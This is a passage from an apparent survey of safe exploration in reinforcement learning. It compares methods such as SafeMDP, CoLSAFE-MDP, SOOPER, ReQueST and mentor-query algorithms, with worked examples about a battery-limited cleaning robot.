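| Without step 5, measuring wherever uncertainty was greatest | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without the return test | Soon reached a place with no safe path onwards |
| Without the safety limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
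| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison is good evidence for using both tests, since the rover failed when either one was removed. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the rover's settings were much less strict than the theorem requires. The theorem's bounds extend √β standard deviations on each side, where β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). B limits the roughness, t is the number of readings and γ is the most information that t readings could provide. Even if γ were only 1, with δ = 0.05 the bounds at the tenth reading would extend more than 200 standard deviations on each side, and the rover would hardly move.

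Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead, which puts the bounds about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. A state that only just passes then has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, if the model is correct. They also had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and useful, but a rover on unfamiliar ground has no practice runs for tuning it.

### A cheaper estimate

A rover may have too little computing power for a Gaussian process with thousands of readings. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of each state. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores running totals of the weights and the weighted readings for each state. A new reading changes only the totals of nearby states, so an update takes the same time however many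 readings the agent already has.

The error in this average has two parts. One comes from sensor noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The other remains however much data is collected, because the values at places up to λ apart may differ by as much as Lλ. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 squares (L = 0.08, λ = 1 and a noise level of 0.04), their formula gives an error of up to 0.33 after one reading, 0.12 after 25 and 0.10 after 100, and this limit never drops below Lλ, or 0.08.

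Like SafeMDP, the algorithm requires an initial safe set, known transitions and a known Lipschitz constant, but it does not require the limit on roughness. Murali and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that once the agent has explored enough, its reward falls short of the best safe reward by at most 2β̄ ÷ (1 − γ), where β̄ is an error target that must be larger than Lλ, and γ here is the discount on later rewards. With their discount of 0.99, this bound is more than 16 points, on a scale where earning 1 point at every step forever gives a discounted total of 100.

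They compared it with SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm by Wachi and Sui that uses Gaussian processes. On an artificial 20 by 20 grid, neither method had a violation and both found similar rewards. They then used Martian terrain data on a 40 by 40 grid, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe.

| Result on the Mars grid | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
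| Violations afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Time spent exploring | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |
| Time spent earning reward afterwards | 35.04 seconds | 75.85 seconds |

The reduction in computing time is convincing because it follows from how the method works. However, the method needs more readings, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge, so it suits a robot with a slow processor and plenty of time.

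Their claim that the algorithm certifies nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674, is harder to accept because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, and a sixth of them were unsafe. The version of SNO-MDP that they ran is also designed to stop expanding its safe set once doing so no longer seems useful for reward. The guarantee covers the Mars run only if the terrain there changes no faster than the constant of 0.08, which they carried over from the artificial grid.

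### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP suit an agent whose movements are predictable, but a robot on a wet floor may not know how far it will slide when it brakes. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study the reverse problem, in which the agent knows which states are forbidden but not where its actions lead. For each action in each state, the agent starts with a list of possible next states that must include the true one.

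Their algorithm, Safe Equilibrium Exploration, alternates between two steps. First, it finds the largest feasible zone, meaning the states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever even if the worst possibility on every list comes true. The agent can try everything in this zone and record what happens. Second, it shortens the lists for actions outside the zone by deleting any outcome that would require an action's effects to change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows. Shorter lists make more actions safe in the worst case, so the zone can grow.

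Suppose a robot has learned that it slides 0.3 metres when braking from 1 metre per second. If sliding distance changes by at most 0.5 metres for each extra metre per second, then the robot slides at most 0.4 metres when braking from 1.2 metres per second. It can rule out any longer slide, so it may brake from that speed half a metre from a wall.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow. In a finite world, the process therefore ends in an equilibrium, where neither can improve the other. The final zone may still leave out some safe actions. Finding every outcome that could be deleted is as hard as the clique problem, which has no known fast solution, so they use a simpler test that misses some. The running time can grow with N³M³, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the length of the longest list.

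They ran the algorithm on three simulated control tasks and measured how much of the true feasible zone the agent found, rather than how much reward it earned. The agent committed no violations in any task. It found the whole zone in the simplest task, pushing an object along a line, 96% when steering a unicycle round an obstacle, and only 52% when controlling a pendulum. These worlds had no randomness, and the starting lists contained the truth, so the absence of violations confirms that the program follows the proof but doesn't show how well a designer could write such lists for a real machine.

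### Checking a plan against many possible worlds

Both the lists and the grids become unmanageable for a machine with many continuous variables, such as a race car. Later methods in this line use a learned model of how the machine moves. ActSafe, published in 2024 by As, Sukhija and colleagues, spends its first episodes exploring where its model is most uncertain, but uses only policies that appear safe even under pessimistic assumptions about the model's errors. It then switches to collecting reward.

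Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that finding the worst case among all plausible models is generally intractable, so earlier methods approximated it in ways that lost the original guarantees. Their algorithm draws a fixed number of models at random and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety limit in all of them with a small margin. As data arrive, the algorithm trims each model to the range the data allow.

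Unlike in ActSafe, the agent maximises reward from the start, but its policy must pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets the requirement.

The method assumes a known kernel, a bound on how far the real machine can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode and the agent reaches a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The cost limit applies to an average, like the one that let the cleaning robot enter the unmeasured room one time in four, so the agent can still enter some unsafe states. Each episode also requires a reset, which they note is difficult to arrange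 in practice.

The guarantee needs enough random models that at least one is close to the truth. Their formula for the number is:

M ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real machine can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With n = 2, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 66,000 models, whereas the experiments with Gaussian processes used 30. Each additional state variable multiplies the formula's result by about 148.

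In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, 30 models were enough to keep the agent within its limits throughout training in all five runs of each task, and the agent earned nearly the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the 30-model agent learned faster than ActSafe. Each run took under 90 minutes on one graphics card.

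Vignola and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which they first trained on 25,000 recorded steps from an earlier safe policy. They measured safety by the energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car improved on the earlier policy and stayed within the limit on average. A version that used only the networks' average prediction lost more energy in collisions. This is the most realistic test of any of these methods, but the theorem doesn't cover these networks, so the case for the car's safety depends on the recorded driving and the experiment.

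### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

A designer who doesn't know the Lipschitz constant may want to choose a very large one to be safe. Yang and colleagues tested this in their simplest task, where they could calculate the true constant, 1.73.

| Assumed constant | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
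| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 10% only slowed the agent down, but overestimating it by 16% stopped the agent almost immediately. With a larger constant, the agent can rule out fewer outcomes outside its zone, and at 2.00 it could add very little to its starting zone.

If the constant is too low, the agent can break the constraint while believing it is safe. Suppose the grip under the cleaning robot can change by 0.4 per metre instead of the assumed 0.2. After a reading of 0.6, the robot would still treat everywhere within 2.5 metres as safe, but the grip could reach the safety limit after only 1.25 metres.

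Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until the agent can explore a reasonable area, without going below the true value. They also describe how to estimate it from recorded data. The designer takes many batches of pairs of data points, finds the steepest change in each batch, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the steepest change possible. This method is sensible if the records cover the kinds of places the agent will go. If they come only from inside the safe set, they will not include a sudden drop just outside it, and the designer cannot tell when the constant has become too low.

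The robot can catch some of these mistakes itself. With a constant of 0.2 and a sensor error of 0.1, two readings taken 1 metre apart can differ by at most 0.4. If they differ by 0.5, either the constant or the sensor's stated accuracy must be wrong. The robot should then stop, raise the constant and recompute its safe set, even if it is outside the new one. SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP do not do this by themselves. They keep the tightest bounds found so far, so a state they have certified stays certified. This is correct as long as the assumptions hold, but a designer should add a way to withdraw a certificate.

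### The doorway

The smoothness assumption fails where it matters most for the cleaning robot, in deciding whether to start a room. For the robot that must finish any room it starts, the margin for starting is 80 square metres minus the room's area. The three possible rooms have margins of 60, 30 and −40 square metres.

Suppose the robot has cleaned a room of 20 square metres, where the margin is 60, and reaches the next door, 4 metres along the corridor. To certify the second room from the first, it needs a constant of no more than 60 ÷ 4 = 15 per metre. But if the second room measures 120 square metres, the margin drops by 100 over those 4 metres, or 25 per metre. Any constant low enough to let the robot in is therefore too low for a building where a large room is next to a small one. More readings in the corridor don't help, because the floor there can be uniform right up to the wall.

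A Gaussian process has the same weakness, although it may be harder to notice. If its kernel depends on distance along the corridor, several small rooms in a row make the robot increasingly confident that the next room is small too. This may be reasonable in a hotel, but in a school the next door could lead to the sports hall.

Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safety cannot be guaranteed without prior knowledge, for example when the safety margin changes abruptly. Yang and colleagues argue that this problem affects every method that expands a safe zone. To enlarge the zone, the agent has to rule out dangerous outcomes outside it, but it can collect data only inside. They conclude that the world must be continuous in some way for the agent to infer from that data what is safe outside the zone.

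Smoothness is still useful inside a room that the robot can leave before it finishes cleaning. Grip and slope often change gradually across a floor, so the robot can extend its safe set as it cleans. But they change abruptly at the edge of a rug or the top of a staircase, so the robot needs a sensor that detects such edges before its wheels reach them.

### What the robot can use instead

The robot needs some other way to infer the size of the room from what it can observe, and a floor plan is the most direct. If the plan gives an area of 65 square metres and is accurate to within 10%, the room measures at most 71.5 square metres, and the robot can start. In the method of Yang and colleagues, such a plan would shorten the lists of possible outcomes before exploration begins. However, somebody may have removed a wall since the architect drew the plan.

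The robot may also be able to work out an upper limit on a room's size from places it has already visited. If it has driven along corridors on all four sides of a block, and the block measures 70 square metres, then no room inside it can be larger than 70 square metres. This assumes only that the room doesn't extend under or over a corridor. The argument is stronger than one from smoothness because it holds however abruptly room sizes change from one door to the next.

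A laser scanner at an open door can measure the room directly, but the visible floor gives only a minimum size, and safety depends on the largest size the room could be. Suppose the robot sees 50 square metres and a gap behind a cupboard. If the outer walls leave space for at most 20 more, the room is no larger than 70 and is safe. If they leave space for 40 more, the room could measure 90, and the robot has to look from another angle or stay out.

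The designer can also measure similarity by features other than physical distance. SafeMDP's test works with any measure of distance between states, so two rooms could count as close if they have the same kind of door, the same type of label and the same spacing to the next door. Two hotel bedrooms on different floors would then be closer to each other than a bedroom and the ballroom beside it. The designer still has to justify assuming that rooms alike in these ways are alike in size.

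Knowledge of typical buildings can make that claim probable, but can't guarantee it. Suppose somebody measures 1,000 randomly chosen hotel bedrooms and finds none larger than 80 square metres. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of such rooms are larger than that. This would satisfy a 5% limit on the risk each time the robot enters a room, but not a rule that allows no violations. The estimate applies only if the robot is in a hotel like the ones surveyed.

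## Learning about danger before the first real trial

A designer can use the survey of hotel bedrooms as evidence about the next room before sending in a robot. A simulator, an older and more careful policy, or people's judgements of imagined behaviour can also replace some dangerous trials. Any of these sources can mislead the agent about cases the source doesn't cover.

### Practising in simulated rooms

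Practice in a simulator helps only if the robot then avoids the same dangers in a room it has never seen. Kenton, Filos and colleagues studied this at Oxford in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019). They trained agents on a limited number of simulated environments, then gave them one attempt at each new environment, with no further learning.

Kenton and colleagues' first environments were 5-by-5 grids, each with one square of lava and one goal. The agent scored 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava and 0 if it did neither within 50 steps. In the harder version, it could see only nearby squares and uncovered the map as it moved. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe.

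Kenton and colleagues' basic agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. After a million training episodes, they measured how the share of new grids on which the agent walked into lava depended on the number of training grids. Even with 1,000 training grids, the DQN walked into lava on some new ones. Agents can fail in this way even when they perform perfectly on their training environments. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly on similar grids, but this required 10,000 training grids.

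Two simple changes reduced the catastrophes significantly, even when the agent had trained on few grids. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates. In one position, a single network gave its highest value to a step into the lava, but the average of all nine did not. The other was a "blocker", a separate network that learned from the training records which actions had ended in lava. If it predicted that the agent's chosen action was too likely to end in lava, the agent took its next-best action instead. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker was too cautious. This trade-off is reasonable if falling into lava is much worse than missing the goal.

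Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every hazard except lava and trained five agents for each training set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Here, combining the five agents hardly reduced the catastrophes. On the grids, the agent reached the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it can't change course once it has jumped. OATML, the Oxford group behind the study, explains that the agent may land in the lava about five steps after jumping. The group also suspects that a combined agent's choices are less consistent from one step to the next.

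The must-finish robot faces a more extreme version of the CoinRun problem, because it may clean 80 square metres between its mistake and the point where it can no longer get back. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a blocker stops only actions that come just before the danger, not ones that make a disaster inevitable many steps later. They also tested whether disagreement among the five agents could warn of a catastrophe in time to call a person. Disagreement improved predictions one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels, but helped less at ten steps ahead or with more training levels.

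### Rooms larger than any in training

The new grids in the Oxford experiments came from the same distribution as the training grids. They had different layouts but were the same size, and each also had a single square of lava. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a robot would behave in a room larger than any it has practised in.

Suppose a designer trains the must-finish robot in simulated rooms of 10 to 80 square metres. Every run ends well and earns 1 point per square metre. A network trained on these results could learn that the score equals the area, and predict 120 points for a room of 120 square metres. The largest room would then look like the best one. In fact, the score equals the area only up to 80 square metres, and the robot loses 200 points in any larger room. Both rules fit every training result exactly, so the robot cannot tell from the data which one is correct.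 Training on a million more rooms below 80 square metres would not change this. Averaging nine networks may not help either, since all nine could learn the same straight line and make the same wrong prediction.

The designer can fix this by simulating larger rooms too. These should include many rooms close to the limit, because a robot trained only on rooms below 70 and above 130 square metres could put the limit anywhere between them. If it set the limit at 100, it would strand itself in a room of 90. The robot also needs evidence of the room's size before it enters, such as a sensor reading at the door. Without it, the robot can learn only how entering turns out on average, which depends on how many large rooms the designer put in the simulator.

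The simulator's rules can also be wrong. If real carpet takes 1.25 units per square metre and the simulator used 1, the true limit is 64 square metres instead of 80. A robot that had learned the limit of 80 would start a room of 70 square metres, which needs 107.5 units for the whole trip.

A designer can prepare the robot for this by varying the rules during practice. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first train an agent in varied environments where failure does no harm. The agent learns a model that includes its uncertainty about how the environment behaves and which states are catastrophic. In a new and dangerous environment, it then plans to avoid actions that could lead to catastrophe. In tests that included driving and handling objects, it earned more reward with fewer failures than agents using other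 adaptation methods. A cleaning robot that had practised on floors using between 0.8 and 1.5 units per square metre could refuse any room above 53 square metres until it had measured the real floor. But it would have no reason to allow for a floor that used 2 units.

### Starting from a cautious policy

A robot can also learn a cautious policy in a simulator and keep it in reserve while it learns a better one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER that does this.

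The cautious policy, or prior policy, can come from a simulator or from recorded data. With a simulator, the designer states how far the real machine may differ from it, and trains a policy that keeps the expected damage within a limit for every difference in that range. For example, if carpet could take up to 25% more charge than in the simulator, the prior policy would start only rooms of up to 64 square metres. With recorded data, the designer penalises the policy during training for going outside the situations that the data cover.

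When the agent starts work, it uses its new policy only while this test holds:

c + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

Here c is the damage so far in the episode, d is the limit, t is the number of steps taken and γ is the usual discount. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the damage still to come if the agent takes action a now and follows the prior policy afterwards. It includes an extra amount for uncertainty about what the actions will do. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent takes the prior policy's action instead.

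Suppose the cleaning robot is allowed to do up to 10 points of damage per job by bumping into furniture, and has done 4 so far. Its new policy selects a short cut between two chairs. The estimate of further damage is 3 points, plus 4 for uncertainty. Ignoring the discount, the total is 11, which is over the limit, so the robot takes the prior policy's longer route. Once it has collected more data, the amount added for uncertainty might fall to 1. The total would then be 8, and the robot could take the short cut.

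The new policy trains inside a model of the world that the agent learns from its own experience. Each simulated run ends where the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore improves by finding safe ways to earn more than the prior policy. A bonus for uncertainty also encourages the agent to collect data that could show more actions to be safe. Without the bonus, the agent might settle for the best policy it can already show to be safe and never discover a better one.

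Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected damage stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe in every world the agent considers possible at the start, and that the agent's model always allows for the machine's true behaviour. Like the proof for SafeMDP, it needs a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on roughness. In the experiments, the uncertainty estimates come from a group of neural networks and are not guaranteed to be wide enough.

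The limit applies to the expected total damage, not to each state. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without resets to future work. Their theory also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which the robot at the door does not. A designer could treat the room's area as uncertainty about where entering leads. The pessimistic estimate would then have to allow for the room being large, and the prior policy would keep the robot in the hall until it had measured the room.

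To test how a policy from a simulator performs under different conditions, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with altered physics in five simulated tasks, then continued the training with the true physics. They compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same prior policies, including two standard ways of solving constrained MDPs. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and it matched or outperformed the other methods wherever those also stayed within it. This is good evidence that the agent should keep the cautious policy available during training instead of using it only as a starting point. However, the experimenters chose how far to alter the physics, and a real building may differ from its simulator by more than the designer allowed for.

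They also tried the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy and stayed within the damage limit throughout.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) want the agent to visit no unsafe states during training. The agent collects its experience with a fixed behaviour policy, which they assume always keeps it within a known safe region. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn from them. For instance, the cleaning robot could wander round the hall and any rooms that a floor plan shows to be small.

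An agent trained this way never experiences anything bad, so it may overestimate actions it has never tried. Ordinary Q-learning makes this worse by always using the highest estimate for the next state. Lim and colleagues replace that maximum with an average that gives more weight to actions the behaviour policy often takes. The target for each update becomes:

r + γλ ln Σₐ π(a | s′) exp(Q(s′, a) ÷ λ)

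Here π(a | s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in the next state s′, and a larger λ keeps the agent closer to that policy. The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) ÷ λ). Lim and colleagues mix a small share of random actions into π so that no probability is zero. They use this mixture only in the calculation, not to collect data.

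Suppose the robot at the door can either enter or clean the hall, and cleaning the hall is worth 10 points. The behaviour policy never enters, but the mixture gives entering a probability of 1%. With λ at 10, the final policy enters 0.4% of the time if the estimate for entering is still at its starting value of zero. If a neural network wrongly predicts 50 points for entering, however, the final policy enters 36% of the time. Raising λ to 40 lowers this to 2.7%, but it also limits how much the robot can improve on the behaviour policy elsewhere. If the behaviour policy is as safe as assumed, the training is safe, but the final policy may still leave the safe region.

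Lim and colleagues tested their method on two small standard tasks. The first was FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, some of them hazardous. Both their method and ordinary Q-learning learned from safe data to outperform the behaviour policy, but their method learned faster and more steadily. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated the values of squares near the hazards.

The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the agent had only a few possible actions, the new method consistently reached the best possible performance, while most of the methods Lim and colleagues compared it with failed or were unstable. The new method did worst when actions were continuous and the behaviour policy was imitated from recorded data. In that case, it became too cautious to do the task well. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy imitated from safe recordings may still do something unsafe,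 so they use such a policy only to learn from the recordings and not to collect new data.

Suppose SOOPER and Safe-Support Q-learning both start with a policy that refuses rooms above 64 square metres, but the real carpet uses only 1 unit per square metre. With SOOPER, the robot could measure the carpet and gradually accept rooms of up to 80 square metres. With Safe-Support Q-learning, it would never collect data from those larger rooms. That restriction is reasonable if even one violation is unacceptable and the designer already has a safe controller. If some damage is tolerable, SOOPER gives the robot a better chance to correct an overcautious starting policy.

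### Judging behaviour that never happened

A person can often recognise danger in a situation that the agent has never been in. Reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, or ReQueST, uses this ability to teach an agent about unsafe states before it reaches them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe the method:

1. The agent learns a model of how its environment behaves from recorded data.
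2. It uses the model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the agent trains a reward model to predict the labels.
4. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts work and uses both models to plan.

The agent generates four types of sequence. The first is behaviour on which several versions of its reward model disagree, because labels for it are likely to teach the agent the most. The agent also generates the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that the person can catch mistakes in the model that the agent would otherwise exploit. It generates behaviour with the lowest predicted reward to add examples of danger, and behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled to add variety.

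The main safety test used a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent started at the lower left during training but at the upper right in the test. For comparison, Reddy and colleagues trained agents on labels for real behaviour only. Those agents rarely went near the trap in training, and their reward models wrongly predicted that continuing up and to the right past the goal was good. The agents crashed in 75% of tests. A robot makes the same mistake if it learns from small rooms that a larger room always earns it more.

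With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the agent never crashed. But a graph in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that the agent completed the task roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

This test favoured the method. The labels came from a program that knew the correct answers, and the agent could imagine itself at any point on the map, even one it could not reach according to its model. Reddy and colleagues describe this part of the design as a sanity check. In a car-racing game, they got the best results when the agent could imagine only behaviour that the model predicted was possible. They also collected the data for the first step by letting the agent act at random, which could lead to unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or reusing one model for many tasks so that the early accidents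 happen only once.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid the danger. People spent another 10 hours drawing curves to show how good or bad each moment of the imagined videos was.

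An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to collect all three apples, but only after more than 900 falls, even in its best case. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, with between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training. The contractors caused all of these falls by mistake while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the training, including the human feedback. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, which is the best evidence for the method because the agent learned to avoid an edge without any examples of falling.

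The method depends on people being able to recognise danger, or at least the approach to it. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot lets go, so there is no nearly unsafe state to label. The must-finish room presents the same difficulty. The robot looks safe as it starts on a room of 120 square metres, and the contractors judged clips of 50 frames, which last less than a second. A person would need to see the whole job, or the size of the room and the state of the battery. The agent's model must also be able to generate such a room, which it may never do if it learned from recordings of small rooms.

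### Practising where mistakes are cheap

Some robots learn from mistakes they make in the real world. *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation* (Sun, Orbik and colleagues, 2021) describes how ReLMM, the room-tidying robot, was trained to pick up socks and toys in an office. Six neural networks predicted whether each possible grasp would succeed, and the robot favoured grasps on which they disagreed. This is a form of optimism, like the rules that would send the cleaning robot into an unmeasured room.

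After training, Sun and colleagues gave the robot 15 minutes to collect the objects in each room and compared it with a hand-written program.

| Room | Hours of practice | Objects collected by ReLMM | Objects collected by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 25.1 | 88% | 75% |
| Obstacles | 36.2 | 93% | 88% |
| Varied objects | 35.7 | 63% | 56% |
| Obstacles and rugs | 50.9 | 78% | 65% |

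They trained the robot only once for each room, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the program had a clear weakness in the room with rugs. Orbik, Sun and Devin, in an article also called *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation*, explain that its designers had built it to look for white objects, which suited another floor, but the white pattern on a carpet distracted it.

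Sun and colleagues chose hardware and a task that let the robot explore optimistically. The robot was small and light, its arm motors stopped when they met resistance, and it used a depth camera to avoid collisions. If it missed a sock, it could try again. After a successful grasp, it put the object down somewhere else at random, which gave it a new problem without a person resetting the room. People still changed its battery about every five hours and sometimes moved objects that were stuck near a wall.

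Sun and colleagues say that ensuring safety was outside the scope of their work. Their results show that a designer can keep a robot's mistakes minor while it learns, not that the robot learned to avoid serious ones. Since people replaced the battery, the robot had no need to learn how to get back to a charger. The rooms measured between 4 and 10 square metres, so it also could not have learned what happens in a room of 120 square metres. Practice rooms like these would still be a good place for the cleaning robot to measure how much charge it uses on a floor.

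Later systems start practising with more knowledge. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) gave four-legged Spot robots some basic knowledge of each task before they practised jobs such as moving chairs and sweeping. The robots reached an average success rate of 80% on four tasks. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot first learned useful ways of handling objects from videos of people, but the videos often didn't teach it exactly where its own gripper should make contact. It then made about 400 attempts in three hours, or one every 27 seconds, and used both successes and failures to correct its predictions. That pace is possible only if failures require almost no repair.

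## Asking a person who knows

When practice can't show whether the next real room is safe, the robot can ask somebody who has been inside it. A caretaker's correct answer is worth at most 17 points to the must-finish robot at the door, the same as a floor plan. But the robot will come to thousands of doors, and if the caretaker had to answer at every one, the robot would save little work compared with cleaning the rooms by hand. The robot therefore has to ask less often as it learns, without ever entering a fatal room on its own judgement.

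### A mentor and a limited number of questions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) turns this into a mathematical problem. At each step, the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who has a fixed policy and shows the agent what to do. Each action has a payoff μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe for all T steps, and the agent's regret is the mentor's probability minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

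As jobs get longer, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks should both approach zero. A small average risk is not enough, because a robot that runs a 0.1% risk at each of 10,000 doors has only a 0.005% chance of getting through them all.

The agent also needs a reason to apply an old answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two situations, then:

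| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Suppose the caretaker has told the robot to enter a room of 50 square metres, and L is 0.01 per square metre. If the robot follows the same advice in a room of 53 square metres, it adds at most 3 percentage points to its risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe if it asks on a shrinking share of steps. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

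For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the range of situations has length 1. A wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.005%. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, and each answer reveals the right action for a whole section, it must guess in the other 9,000 and gets about half wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Asking more questions would help here, but as long as the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks as the number of steps grows, the proof can always use more sections than the agent has questions.

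### When questions can become rare

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy follows a simple pattern. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity partly by VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which a class of policies can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "enter any room up to c square metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule allows a large room and forbids a smaller one. The situations must also arise partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent could keep choosing rooms between the largest the caretaker has accepted and the smallest the caretaker has refused, and the robot would never finish learning the limit. Classes that are simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, don't need the randomness.

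Their algorithm knows which class the mentor's policy belongs to, and works roughly as follows:

1. The agent gives a weight to each of a set of candidate policies. On randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. On other steps, it draws a candidate according to the weights and notes which action that candidate recommends.
3. It looks through its record of answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action.
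4. If even that situation is too different from the present one, it asks. Otherwise, it acts.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Under these assumptions, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. The agent's regret is now the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same place. A stranded robot's regret therefore keeps growing by whatever the mentor would have earned, whereas asymptotic optimality could still count that robot as a success.

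The safety guarantee also leads to a guarantee about reward, because the agent never sees a payoff. It behaves the same whatever the payoffs are, so it is safe under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Under some of these functions, it is a catastrophe to miss the states that the mentor would have reached, so an agent that is safe under all of them must reach states about as good as the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent's regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in safety.

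The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Without the constant factors, this gives the following figures for a million decisions:

| Features describing a situation | Questions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 178,000 | 18% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the questions become only slightly rarer when there are many features, and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and learns only from the mentor's answers. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could considerably reduce the number of questions.

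They also assume that the agent observes the whole state, which the cleaning robot does not. Two doors may look identical to the robot, while the caretaker knows that one leads to an office and the other to a ballroom. If the caretaker lets the robot into the office, the robot then matches the ballroom door to the office door and goes in without asking. A designer can fix this by including the door's identity, or a measurement of the room, in what the robot observes.

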